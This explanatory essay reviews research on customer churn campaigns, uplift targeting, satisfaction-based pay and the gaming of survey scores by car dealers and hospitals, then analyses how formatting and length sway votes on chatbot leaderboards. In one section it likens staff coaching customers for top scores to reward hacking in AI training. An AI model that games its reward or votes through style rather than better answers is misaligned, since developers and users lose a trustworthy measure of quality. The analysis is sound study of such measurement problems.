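Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested the remedy with a South American mobile phone company. Its customers paid a fixed sum each month and received somewhat more in credit, so $30 might buy $40. Customers who ran out could buy more, but without the bonus, so heavy users could save money by moving to a larger plan. Customers had no contract and could leave at any time.

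The researchers selected 64,147 customers who had spent more than $47 a month for three months. On average, these customers were on plans costing about $37 but spent about $114. A lottery put 10,058 of them in a control group, which the company did not contact. The company phoned the other 54,089 and encouraged them to move to its $47 or $63 plan. For each customer, at least one of these plans would have been cheaper in all three previous months. Customers who accepted within a month got an extra $15 of credit in each of the next three months.

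Over those three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had tried to help left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. That difference of 3.6 percentage points means the campaign drove away about 1,950 customers, more than twice the 828 who accepted the offer. Customers who stayed did not spend more than those in the control group.

The fair comparison is between the control group and everyone the company called, whatever they answered. Among the 828 who accepted, only 5.9% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group, and the company could easily have called this a success. But customers who were already planning to leave had little reason to accept a new plan, so the 5.9% reflects customers' existing intentions as well as the effect of the offer.

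Comparing retention before and after a campaign can mislead in another way. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues give an example with 500 loyal customers, 70% of whom stay each year, and 500 less loyal ones, 20% of whom stay. Overall retention is 45% in the first year and climbs to 70% within five years as the less loyal customers leave, although no customer has become more loyal. A company that started a retention programme in the first year might take credit for the whole rise.

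The trial shows that the calls increased churn, but it doesn't show that better plans did, because the calls hardly changed which plans people were on. About 3.4% of the customers in the treatment group moved to one of the recommended plans, compared with 1.5% of the control group, who could switch to them without encouragement. Overspending may well make customers leave, and a company that quietly moved everyone to the cheapest plan might have kept more of them. But this company could only try to reduce overspending by phoning customers, and the calls had other effects.

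A developer who wants a model to be better organised faces the same difficulty. Rewarding answers that seem organised may also change the answers in other ways.

### Why the calls drove customers away

Ascarza and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the calls reduced inertia. Many phone customers stay with a plan or company because they never think about switching. A call about other plans reminds them that switching is possible and easy, and some then look at what competitors offer.

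To test this, the researchers looked at customers who had rejected the offer and so had no $15 credit to attract them. In this group, 8.2% later changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for the kinds of customers who tend to reject offers. This is decent evidence that the calls made people more willing to switch plans. The calls may also have made people look at competitors, but that is a guess, because the researchers could not see where departing customers went.

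The second mechanism is that the calls drew attention to past spending. Someone who hears that a different plan would have been cheaper also hears that they have been paying too much. According to Ascarza and colleagues, this awakened a wish to leave among customers who were already at risk. They point to the customers who reacted worst, whose spending had been falling or had varied a lot from month to month:

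| Customers | Left without a call | Left after a call | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4% | 10.0% | 3.6 |
| Steadier spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |
| More variable spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 |
| Rising spending | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Falling spending | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 |

These figures show that some customers reacted much more strongly than others, but they are weak evidence that the ones who reacted most were already likely to leave. Among customers who were not called, those with falling spending left slightly less often than those with rising spending. The regression that linked falling spending to a higher risk of leaving included both called and uncalled customers, and 84% of them had been called. Its result therefore mixed customers' risk before the campaign with their reaction to it.

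A simpler explanation would be that people dislike sales calls. Ascarza and colleagues checked this using another of the company's campaigns, which texted about 141,000 customers an offer of a discounted handset if they signed an 18-month contract. Of those who declined, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But fewer than 40 of the roughly 9,150 people in the control group left, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A text message is also less intrusive than a phone call. The researchers acknowledge that distrust, or resistance to being told what to do, may have contributed to the departures.

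They also asked whether the company could have run the campaign on a smaller group. They picked about 2,560 customers with both low overspending and steady spending. In this group, 8.1% of those who got the call left, compared with 8.8% of those who didn't. Calling only these customers would almost certainly have been better than calling everyone. There is no good evidence that it would have been better than calling nobody, because the difference of 0.66 percentage points has a standard error of 1.55.

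### Predicting who will leave and who will respond

In the table of departures, the first column of figures gives the risk that a customer leaves if the company does nothing, and the last column gives the customer's response to the call. A company that wants to reduce churn needs to know the response, but most of its data is about risk. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues think researchers have also devoted "an inordinate amount of effort" to predicting churn and much less to deciding whom to contact and what to offer.

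For a customer with characteristics x, such as age and past spending, the two quantities are

risk(x) = P(leaves | x, no offer)

lift(x) = P(leaves | x, no offer) − P(leaves | x, offer)

where P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". Lift is positive if the offer makes the customer more likely to stay and negative if it drives the customer away. Knowing the risk exactly would not reveal the lift, because the second term in the formula for lift concerns what happens after an offer.

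Suppose a company has three groups of 1,000 customers and can afford to make an offer to one of them:

| Group | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Departures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have mostly made up their minds | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| Are undecided | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Have forgotten they could leave | 100 | 140 | −40 |

A perfect churn model would rank the first group highest. The company would send its offers there and prevent 10 departures, when it could have prevented 60 by choosing the second group. If it had money left to continue down the ranking, it would eventually reach the third group and start losing customers.

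*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) proposes that companies rank customers by lift instead. Lift is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the offer, so the company has to run a pilot that gives the offer to customers chosen at random. The American Marketing Association describes the procedure in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. After the pilot, the company fits a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate how the offer's effect varies with customers' characteristics and past behaviour. It then makes the offer to the remaining customers with the highest estimated lift.

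Ascarza used two field experiments to compare choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by lift, the amount an offer is predicted to reduce that risk. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East sent text messages offering bonus credit to customers who topped up their accounts. Choosing customers by lift reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by risk. In some cases, making the offer to the customers at highest risk increased churn.

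These gains come from simulations, as Grewal notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (2019). Neither company ran one campaign aimed at high-risk customers and another aimed at responsive ones. But the simulations are much better evidence than a churn model would be, because each company had assigned its offer at random. Within any group that a targeting rule selects, an analyst can therefore compare customers who got the offer with similar ones who didn't.

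A developer looking at votes between chatbot answers is in the same position as a company with a churn model. The developer wants to know how much an answer would improve if the model wrote it differently, and this can vary between prompts, just as lift varies between customers.

### A campaign that kept likely leavers

Ascarza claims that customers at high risk are not necessarily the best targets, but they may still respond well in some cases. *Target the ego or target the group* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, 2018) reports such a case at a telecommunications company that sold television, internet and telephone service to more than a million households.

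The researchers first built a model to predict which households would leave. Its most important predictors included how long the household had been a customer, whether it was still under contract and how much more it was paying than the cheapest competitor charged for similar services. Each month for eight months, some of the likely leavers were randomly put on a list for the company's call centre. When staff reached a household, they tried to find out whether it was thinking of leaving and offered it a deal to stay.

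Of the likely leavers who were not on the list, 17.2% left. Being on the list lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, or about one fewer departure for every 53 households listed. Departures among the likely leavers fell by a further 1.3 points when the company also called their friends, whom it identified from records of evening and weekend calls between households. The friends themselves did not become any less likely to leave. The calls raised the estimated long-term value of the likely leavers by 2.1%, or by 6.4% when the company also listed their friends.

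The campaign was therefore worthwhile, but the calls reduced departures by only about 11%. The model had picked these households as likely to leave, yet about 83% of them would have stayed without a call, so the company risked giving discounts to people who didn't need one. The trial covered only the likely leavers and their friends, so it doesn't show whether another group of customers would have responded better.

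Phone calls reduced churn among these households but increased it in South America. To explain the difference, Godinho de Matos and colleagues point out that the households were locked into contracts for a time, while the South American customers could leave simply by running down their credit. Reminding customers that other companies exist is riskier when they can leave the same day.

This can't be the whole explanation, because they also describe an experiment in which an offer reduced churn among prepaid customers. The company chose 961 customers whose accounts it was about to suspend because they had not topped up, and gave free credit to about two-thirds of them at random. Those who got the credit used their phones 35% more, and both they and their friends were less likely to leave. The South American company had offered credit too, but only to customers who agreed to a more expensive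 plan. Whether the credit is free or requires a more expensive plan may therefore matter as much as the contract.

In an earlier study, also described by Godinho de Matos and colleagues, a pay-TV company contacted the 30% of its customers who were most likely to leave. It invited some to a special event, gave others free cinema tickets and asked the rest to fill in a satisfaction survey. All three lowered churn, and the survey was the most profitable because it cost almost nothing. A company that surveys its customers to find out what would keep them may therefore change how likely they are to stay just by asking.

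### Estimating what satisfaction is worth without an experiment

A company can't randomly assign how satisfied each customer will be. It can compare satisfied customers with dissatisfied ones, but *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty* (Huang and Sudhir, 2021) describes three reasons this comparison may give the wrong answer.

If satisfaction and loyalty both come from the same survey, people who give high marks to everything will make the two seem more closely connected than they are. This bias exaggerates the effect of satisfaction. Errors in the satisfaction ratings do the opposite. A customer may tick a box without thinking, or may never give a 5 to anyone. In a simple regression with random errors of this kind,

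estimated effect = true effect × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

where V(true) is the variance of customers' real satisfaction and V(error) is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, the regression finds only half of the true effect. Finally, something outside the data may affect both satisfaction and loyalty. A customer who expects a lot from the company, for instance, may be harder to please and also have other reasons to stay or leave. This can push the estimate in either direction.

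Huang and Sudhir found a substitute for random assignment in a credit card company's call centre. Calls went to whichever employee was free, so two customers with the same problem could get employees of different skill by chance. The researchers measured each employee's skill by the average satisfaction rating from callers in other months. They then tracked about 42,000 customers who had called in January 2009 and rated the service from 1 to 5, to see how many lost or cancelled a card over the next 18 months.

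Their method uses only the differences in satisfaction that come from the luck of the draw. Statisticians call employee skill an instrumental variable here. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of satisfaction = difference in departures / difference in satisfaction

where both differences are between customers who got more skilled employees and those who got less skilled ones. For example, if the first group rated their calls 0.1 points higher and left 0.23 percentage points less often, one extra point of satisfaction would reduce departures by 2.3 percentage points. Careless ratings don't bias the result, because customers who tick boxes at random are as likely to reach a skilled employee as anyone else.

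Huang and Sudhir estimate that raising satisfaction with a single call by 0.4 points lowers the chance of losing the customer by 0.93 percentage points. This is a substantial effect for one call, since about 9% of customers left over the period. An ordinary regression gave a reduction of 0.47 percentage points, about half as much. The company would expect to earn an extra $15.10 per customer based on Huang and Sudhir's estimate, but only $7.70 based on the ordinary regression, so relying on the regression would lead it to spend too little on service.

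The ordinary regression also underestimated the effect when the measure of loyalty was a survey question about recommending the company to a friend. Huang and Sudhir might have expected an overestimate here, since the satisfaction rating and the recommendation answer came from the same survey. Errors in the ratings, missing variables or both must have outweighed that bias. So a correlation between satisfaction and loyalty can understate or overstate the benefit of improving service, and a company can't correct for this just by adjusting every correlation downward.

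The effect was larger for calls that were difficult to handle or important to the customer. Huang and Sudhir suggest that the company create elite teams for these calls, a choice again based on how much customers respond. Callers who asked for a change in their interest rate gave an average rating of 3.2, compared with 4.3 for all callers. But a low rating by itself doesn't show that better service would help, since some of these callers were unhappy because their request was refused.

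The method works only if skilled employees affect loyalty solely by making customers more satisfied, which may not be quite true. A good employee might talk a caller out of cancelling without leaving them any happier, and the estimate would wrongly include this as an effect of satisfaction. Calls to cancel a card made up only 2.9% of the total, but 60% of those customers left, so even a few successful conversations could matter. The estimate also applies only to satisfaction gained by handling calls better. If employees raised their ratings by asking callers for a 5, the company should not expect the same gain in loyalty.

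## What happens when staff are paid by satisfaction scores

Employees have the most reason to ask customers for a top score when their pay depends on it. Many companies still tie pay to satisfaction scores, because paying for sales alone can reward the wrong behaviour. A salesperson who pressures someone into buying an expensive extra raises this month's sales, but the customer may never come back.

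### Why a company might pay for satisfaction

*Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, 1994) models this problem mathematically. Employees divide their work between ephemeral effort, which affects only current purchases, and enduring effort, which also affects later ones. Customers decide how much to buy based on the company's initial reputation, the employees' efforts and the price. The company wants to maximise its long-term profits, while employees want to maximise their own expected benefit and may care less about the company's future than its owners do.

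The company can't see how employees divide their effort, but customers' satisfaction today gives it some idea before that effort affects later sales. It can therefore make pay depend on both sales and satisfaction. In *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* (1996), the same three researchers restate their main result that employees who maximise a suitably weighted sum of satisfaction and sales, minus costs, choose the efforts that maximise the company's long-term profits.

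A simplified example shows how to choose the weight. Suppose a salesperson puts in a units of ephemeral effort and b units of enduring effort. These bring in a profit of a + b this year and another b next year. The effort costs the salesperson a²/2 + b²/2 in the same units of money, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The company has to cover this cost, or the salesperson will work elsewhere. It therefore wants to maximise

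a + 2b − a²/2 − b²/2

which requires a = 1 and b = 2. But a salesperson who earns a commission equal to this year's profit, and doesn't care about next year, will choose a = 1 and b = 1.

Now the company adds a bonus of w for each point of satisfaction, where satisfaction equals b plus a random error. The salesperson then chooses b = 1 + w, so a bonus of 1 produces the effort the company wants.

The best bonus is smaller if the salesperson already cares about next year, or if the score is imprecise. Imprecision matters because it makes pay uncertain, and the company has to compensate people for that risk. With both included, the best bonus is

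w = (1 − d) / (1 + N)

where d is the fraction of next year's profit that the salesperson takes into account, and N is the salesperson's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the error. If d is 0.25, the best bonus is 0.75 with an exact score and 0.50 when N is 0.5. In the 1994 model, too, the right reliance on satisfaction depends on how precisely the company can measure it and how much employees focus on the short term.

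*Customer Satisfaction Incentives* also recommends surveying former and potential customers, and asking about competitors' products. Like a retention rate, an average taken only from current customers can rise because unhappy customers have left. The paper also recommends giving separate weights to groups of customers who find it easier or harder to switch.

*Channel Coordination Mechanisms for Customer Satisfaction* models a manufacturer that sells through retailers. In the model, the manufacturer does better to pay a satisfaction bonus if the retailer focuses on the short term, and to help with the cost of satisfying customers if the retailer already thinks about the long term.

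### When staff can raise the score without better service

Suppose the salesperson can also coach customers by asking for top marks, which raises the score but does nothing for profit. In the training of an AI model, this would be reward hacking. If c units of coaching cost the salesperson c²/2 and raise the score by g × c, the best bonus falls to

w = (1 − d) / (1 + N + g²)

With d at 0.25 and N at 0.5, as before, the results are:

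| Points gained per unit of coaching (g) | Best bonus | Share of the rise in scores due to coaching | Company's gain from a bonus of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 80% | −0.31 |

A company that overlooks coaching would set the bonus at 0.50. In the last row, this would leave it worse off than if it paid no bonus, because it would be paying mostly for coaching. Its satisfaction scores would still rise by 2.5 points, the biggest rise of any company, compared with 0.5 points if coaching were impossible.

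### Car dealers ask for a perfect 10

Car manufacturers survey recent buyers and use the results to reward dealers. According to Edmunds' *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, dealerships with better scores are more likely to get in-demand models, and a salesperson's pay and perhaps job can depend on perfect 10s. In Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don't Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015), one salesperson said that an 8 out of 10 for the dealership's snacks could cost them $100 of a $150 commission.

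Salespeople paid by satisfaction scores try to influence customers' survey answers. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) describes dealers offering an oil change, a tank of petrol or a restaurant voucher to customers who filled in the survey in the sales manager's office. The surveys were usually not anonymous, and at least one dealer told a customer who had given poor scores not to come back. The trade publication CBT News advises dealers to tell customers that anything less than a perfect score is a "Fail", but also warns them to follow the manufacturer's rules because violations can lead to penalties and disqualified surveys.

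A dealer can also raise its average without influencing anyone's answer, by encouraging only satisfied customers to respond. The market research magazine Quirk's counts this as manipulation. Suppose 80 of a dealer's customers would give it a 10 and 20 would give it a 6, for an average of 9.2. If reminders lead 60 of the satisfied customers to respond but only 5 of the others, the average rises to 9.7.

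Customers have little reason to refuse when a salesperson asks for a high score, because they lose nothing by giving one. Hauser and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where one department rates another on a scale from one to five. Departments tend to give uniformly high ratings if the people they rate can see who gave which score and management never questions the results. In one company, a department had to reduce the number of defects its internal customer found. The customer found fewer only by letting more defects through to final assembly, where they required more rework.

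The dealer examples show that when a bonus requires a perfect score, an 8 can cost a salesperson as much as a 2. Manufacturers then lose the information they need to tell a good visit with bad snacks from a terrible one. The examples are anecdotes, so they can't show how common coaching is or how much it inflates the average.

### Satisfied patients, higher spending and more deaths

A satisfied patient may not know whether the care was any good. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied 51,946 adults in a national US survey between 2000 and 2007. The survey followed each person for two years, and the researchers compared satisfaction in the first year with use of health care in the second. They also tracked deaths until the end of 2006 among about 36,000 people who had joined the survey by 2005.

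The researchers divided patients into four groups by satisfaction and adjusted for differences in health and other characteristics. The medical news publication The Hospitalist reports how the most satisfied group compared with the least satisfied:

- The odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher.
- Total spending on health care was 9% higher, and so was spending on prescription drugs.
- The risk of death was 26% higher.

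In all, 1,396 people (3.8%) died, so the last figure means very roughly one extra death per 100 patients. The most satisfied patients did have lower odds of visiting an emergency department, according to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests, drugs and procedures, some of which do harm. But the deaths are hard to explain this way. Sirovich, a doctor whose response to the study is quoted in MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, found it worrying that deaths differed so much more than the more immediate outcomes did. Even if hospital care caused every death, and deaths rose in proportion to admissions, 12% more admissions would produce only 12% more deaths.

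The satisfied patients may have been sicker to begin with, since people with a serious illness see their doctors more often and may come to value them more. When the researchers left out patients in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the results for spending and hospital use hardly changed. But a survey can't record everything about a person's health. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues later acknowledged in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) that the first study's estimates were imprecise because it had few deaths. They also acknowledged that critics thought it had not adjusted enough for illness.

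The health researcher Hays presents a reanalysis by Xu and colleagues (2014) of the same data, which separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. Unpreventable deaths were at least 20% more common among the most satisfied patients than among the least satisfied. This suggests that the satisfied patients were sicker, because treatment quality should have made less difference to these deaths, but it doesn't rule out harm from treatment. In the two middle satisfaction groups, preventable deaths were 27% and 28% more common than among the least satisfied, but these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no difference.

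Illness isn't a complete explanation either. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used the 2010–2011 rounds of the same survey, with 10,157 adults, and found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied. Higher spending also went with higher satisfaction, as in the earlier study.

Other research contradicts the idea that unnecessary care wins approval. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients whose doctors provided different amounts of care with little medical value. Patients who got more of it did not give meaningfully better ratings. They also reported more appointments running late, and their score for timeliness was 0.45 points lower on a 10-point scale.

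Studies have often found better results at hospitals with more satisfied patients. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues, who found fewer readmissions within 30 days at hospitals where patients were more satisfied with their care and discharge planning. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, spent $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals with higher patient ratings. These correlations have the same weakness as Fenton's, since a well-run hospital may please patients and avoid complications for separate reasons.

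Fenton's study is poor evidence that satisfying patients makes them more likely to die. It also can't show what happens when a hospital's income depends on satisfaction, because nobody's pay depended on the survey it used.

### Why Medicare stopped paying for pain scores

Medicare did base part of its payments to hospitals on a different survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). It asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain. As Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* reports, it also asked how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

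During the opioid epidemic, doctors worried that patient survey questions about pain encouraged them to prescribe too many opioids. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, a hospital doctor told interviewers that hospitals wanted to avoid any "not satisfied" answers about pain, whatever dose of medication that took. The federal health department acknowledged the complaints in July 2016 but said the questions had "a very limited connection" to Medicare payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*.

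The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, removed the pain questions from the payment formula anyway. CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but that it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure doctors might feel. AHA's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change, other actions to combat opioid epidemic* (2016) reported that the proposal was to keep asking the questions and publishing the answers. CMS was also testing new questions about pain.

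For the payments to cause overprescribing in the way doctors feared, hospitals had to believe that opioids would improve their scores, and doctors had to prescribe more as a result. Most of the research is about whether opioids actually improve scores, and the results conflict. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* cites studies of adults in which giving painkillers did not correlate with satisfaction, and others that linked pain management to how patients rated their care.

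In October 2018, a New York hospital system adopted a policy of prescribing fewer opioids. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found that prescriptions after hip surgery fell, but satisfaction scores did not change significantly. The study examined an actual change in prescribing, but it compared 88 patients from before the policy with only 25 from after it. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 0.45 standard deviations in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

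Even if opioids don't improve scores, the payments could still have increased prescribing, because doctors act on what they believe will improve their scores. The interviews suggest that some doctors believed opioids would, but interviews can't show how many extra prescriptions resulted. Comparing prescriptions before and after the rule change wouldn't show that number either, because the government introduced other measures against the opioid epidemic at the same time.

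### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most obvious remedy for coaching is to base pay on an outcome that a customer's answer can't change, such as whether a car buyer returns or a patient needs to be readmitted. The hospital studies offer some support for using readmissions as a check on satisfaction scores, but they didn't test readmissions as a basis for pay. Someone without a stake in the result also has to record the outcome, because even a count of something real can become useless, as it did in the department that let defects through.

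*Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* proposes making a generous rating costly to the person who gives it. Suppose a marketing department relies on technology from a research department. Marketing rates the technology by choosing what percentage of its own bonus will depend on market results, and the researchers' reward rises with that percentage. If the technology is poor, choosing a high percentage to please the researchers puts marketing's bonus at risk. The model even allows for the researchers offering favours to marketing in return for a higher rating. The paper makes its case mathematically rather than through a trial. The scheme also requires the company to pay both departments for taking on more risk, and it would be hard to use with car buyers because they don't get a bonus.

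Car manufacturers can disqualify surveys when they catch a dealer coaching customers, but this gives dealers a reason to coach more discreetly. In *Your Best Employees Work for Love, Not Money*, Bain consultants who helped create a popular measure of customer feedback question the usual practice of tying everyone's pay to such measures. A company that stops paying staff for high scores can still use the scores to find problems, and staff have less reason to distort them. The plan to keep asking hospital patients about pain without basing hospitals' payments on the answers followed the same reasoning, although hospitals still had their reputations to protect.

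A separate survey that doesn't affect anyone's pay can show whether higher scores reflect better service. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* used one to study a rule that made large US medical practices publish their patients' ratings. The researchers compared practices of 50 to 89 clinicians with practices of 111 to 150, before and after the rule, using a different Medicare survey with similar questions. If a practice's published ratings rise but its patients' answers to the other survey don't improve, coaching or selective reporting is a more likely explanation than better care.

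## Formatting and votes on chatbot leaderboards

On public leaderboards, visitors vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, and a company whose model ranks near the top gets attention from the press and investors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by leaderboard scores.

Visitors to chatbot leaderboards tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting. A leaderboard can adjust its ratings for this, but doing so makes the ratings more accurate only if voters were rewarding the formatting itself, rather than better answers that happened to be formatted.

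### How votes become ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, then learns the models' names.

Arena ranks models using the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score, or strength, for each model rather than for each answer. Ranking them by share of votes won would favour any model that happened to face weak opponents.

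The formula can compare two models that have never competed directly, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. Leaderboards then convert the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead 53%.

### Adding style to the formula

In 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that style was part of the reason. That August it published *Does style matter?*, which introduced style control. This method adds four features to the ranking formula: an answer's length and how many headers, bold phrases and lists it contains.

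P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability. Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then standardized. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) is very different from one of 20, while 520 and 500 are nearly the same.

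The γs can be estimated separately from the models' strengths because the same models meet many times. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, the γ for length is positive. LMSYS got these results:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

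A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning. Most of the apparent advantage of lists disappears once the formula includes length, because long answers contain more lists. Factors that affect satisfaction also share credit in this way when they overlap.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A's lead in strength is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, or 70 rating points. With style control, length accounts for 0.249 of this, leaving 0.156, or 27 points. The adjusted ratings predict that A would win only 54% of votes if both models' answers were the same length.

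When the formula included all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was still observational. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better.

The earlier headings example shows how large the resulting error can be. Its evaluator ignores headings, but answers with headings win 65% of the time because they are more often good. Style control would estimate a coefficient of 0.62 for headings. If one model always uses headings and another never does, this would reduce the first model's lead by about 108 points, even though the evaluator awarded all of those points for quality.

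Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which re-estimated the coefficients from two new sets of votes. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first set, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.394 in the second. The right size of the adjustment may therefore depend on who is voting and on what. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for models that search the web because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

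Other adjustments are easier to justify because they correct for something that, unlike length or organisation, can't make an answer better. In May 2026, for example, Arena found that voters in one type of comparison favoured whichever model was on the left, and it added a term to the formula to remove this effect.

### What 137,293 French votes show

The largest public analysis of style outside Arena comes from *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which describes an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors don't need an account, and many come from schools and universities.

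Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from the site, leaving out ties. They measured only the text that was on the screen when each person voted, since 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. Their main formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes and 116 models. This table gives the increase in the odds of winning when an answer has more of a feature by one standard deviation:

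| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

If two answers would otherwise be evenly matched, 27% higher odds give the one with more bold text a 56% chance of winning. With 19% higher odds the chance is 54%, and with 11% it is 53%. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because bold had an association of 20.4% in that same sample before the researchers added length and language.

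The estimates control for which model wrote each answer. Without that control, the estimate for bold would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%, so much of the raw association arises because models with higher win rates also use more bold text. Treating 29.1% as the gain from adding bold would include the effect of those models' other strengths.

Varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than bold text was. Answers with more variety in each stretch of 50 words had 16.8% higher odds of winning. Three other measures of variety gave lower figures, between 11.7% and 13.3%. The researchers avoid calling this a preference for rich vocabulary, because more specific answers also use more varied words. If voters like specific answers, training a model to use more synonyms won't help it win votes.

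The value of formatting also seems to depend on the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming prompts but 6.1% lower odds on writing prompts. Bold text was positively associated with winning in eight of nine kinds of task. The exception was translation, where there is usually nothing to emphasise. These results would make sense if voters like formatting when it is useful. But the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated, and the estimate for translation was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

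### Less credit for bold in longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer. In these, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% when the visitor asked at least one more question. After controlling for length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary hardly changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

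Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers are signals that help readers find what matters. They cite a review of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning on average. A voter who has seen only one answer from each model may rely on these signals. After asking several questions, the voter also knows which model follows instructions and responds to corrections.

This is a reasonable guess, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tasks or habits. The measurement may also explain part of the drop, because the researchers added up the formatting across all the answers in a conversation, and ten extra bold phrases are less conspicuous in four answers than in one. That can't be the whole explanation, because they counted lists the same way and the association for lists fell only from 9.0% to 7.8%.

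### New rankings, but no better match with benchmarks

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

The live Compar:IA leaderboard, which applies its own version of style control by default, showed even larger changes on 27 July 2026. Switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The change looks like a correction for GPT-5.3, if one expects it to be among the best models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 15th to 27th while the less capable Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed in 4th.

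Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes, to check whether the adjusted rankings were better. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many skills) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
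| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
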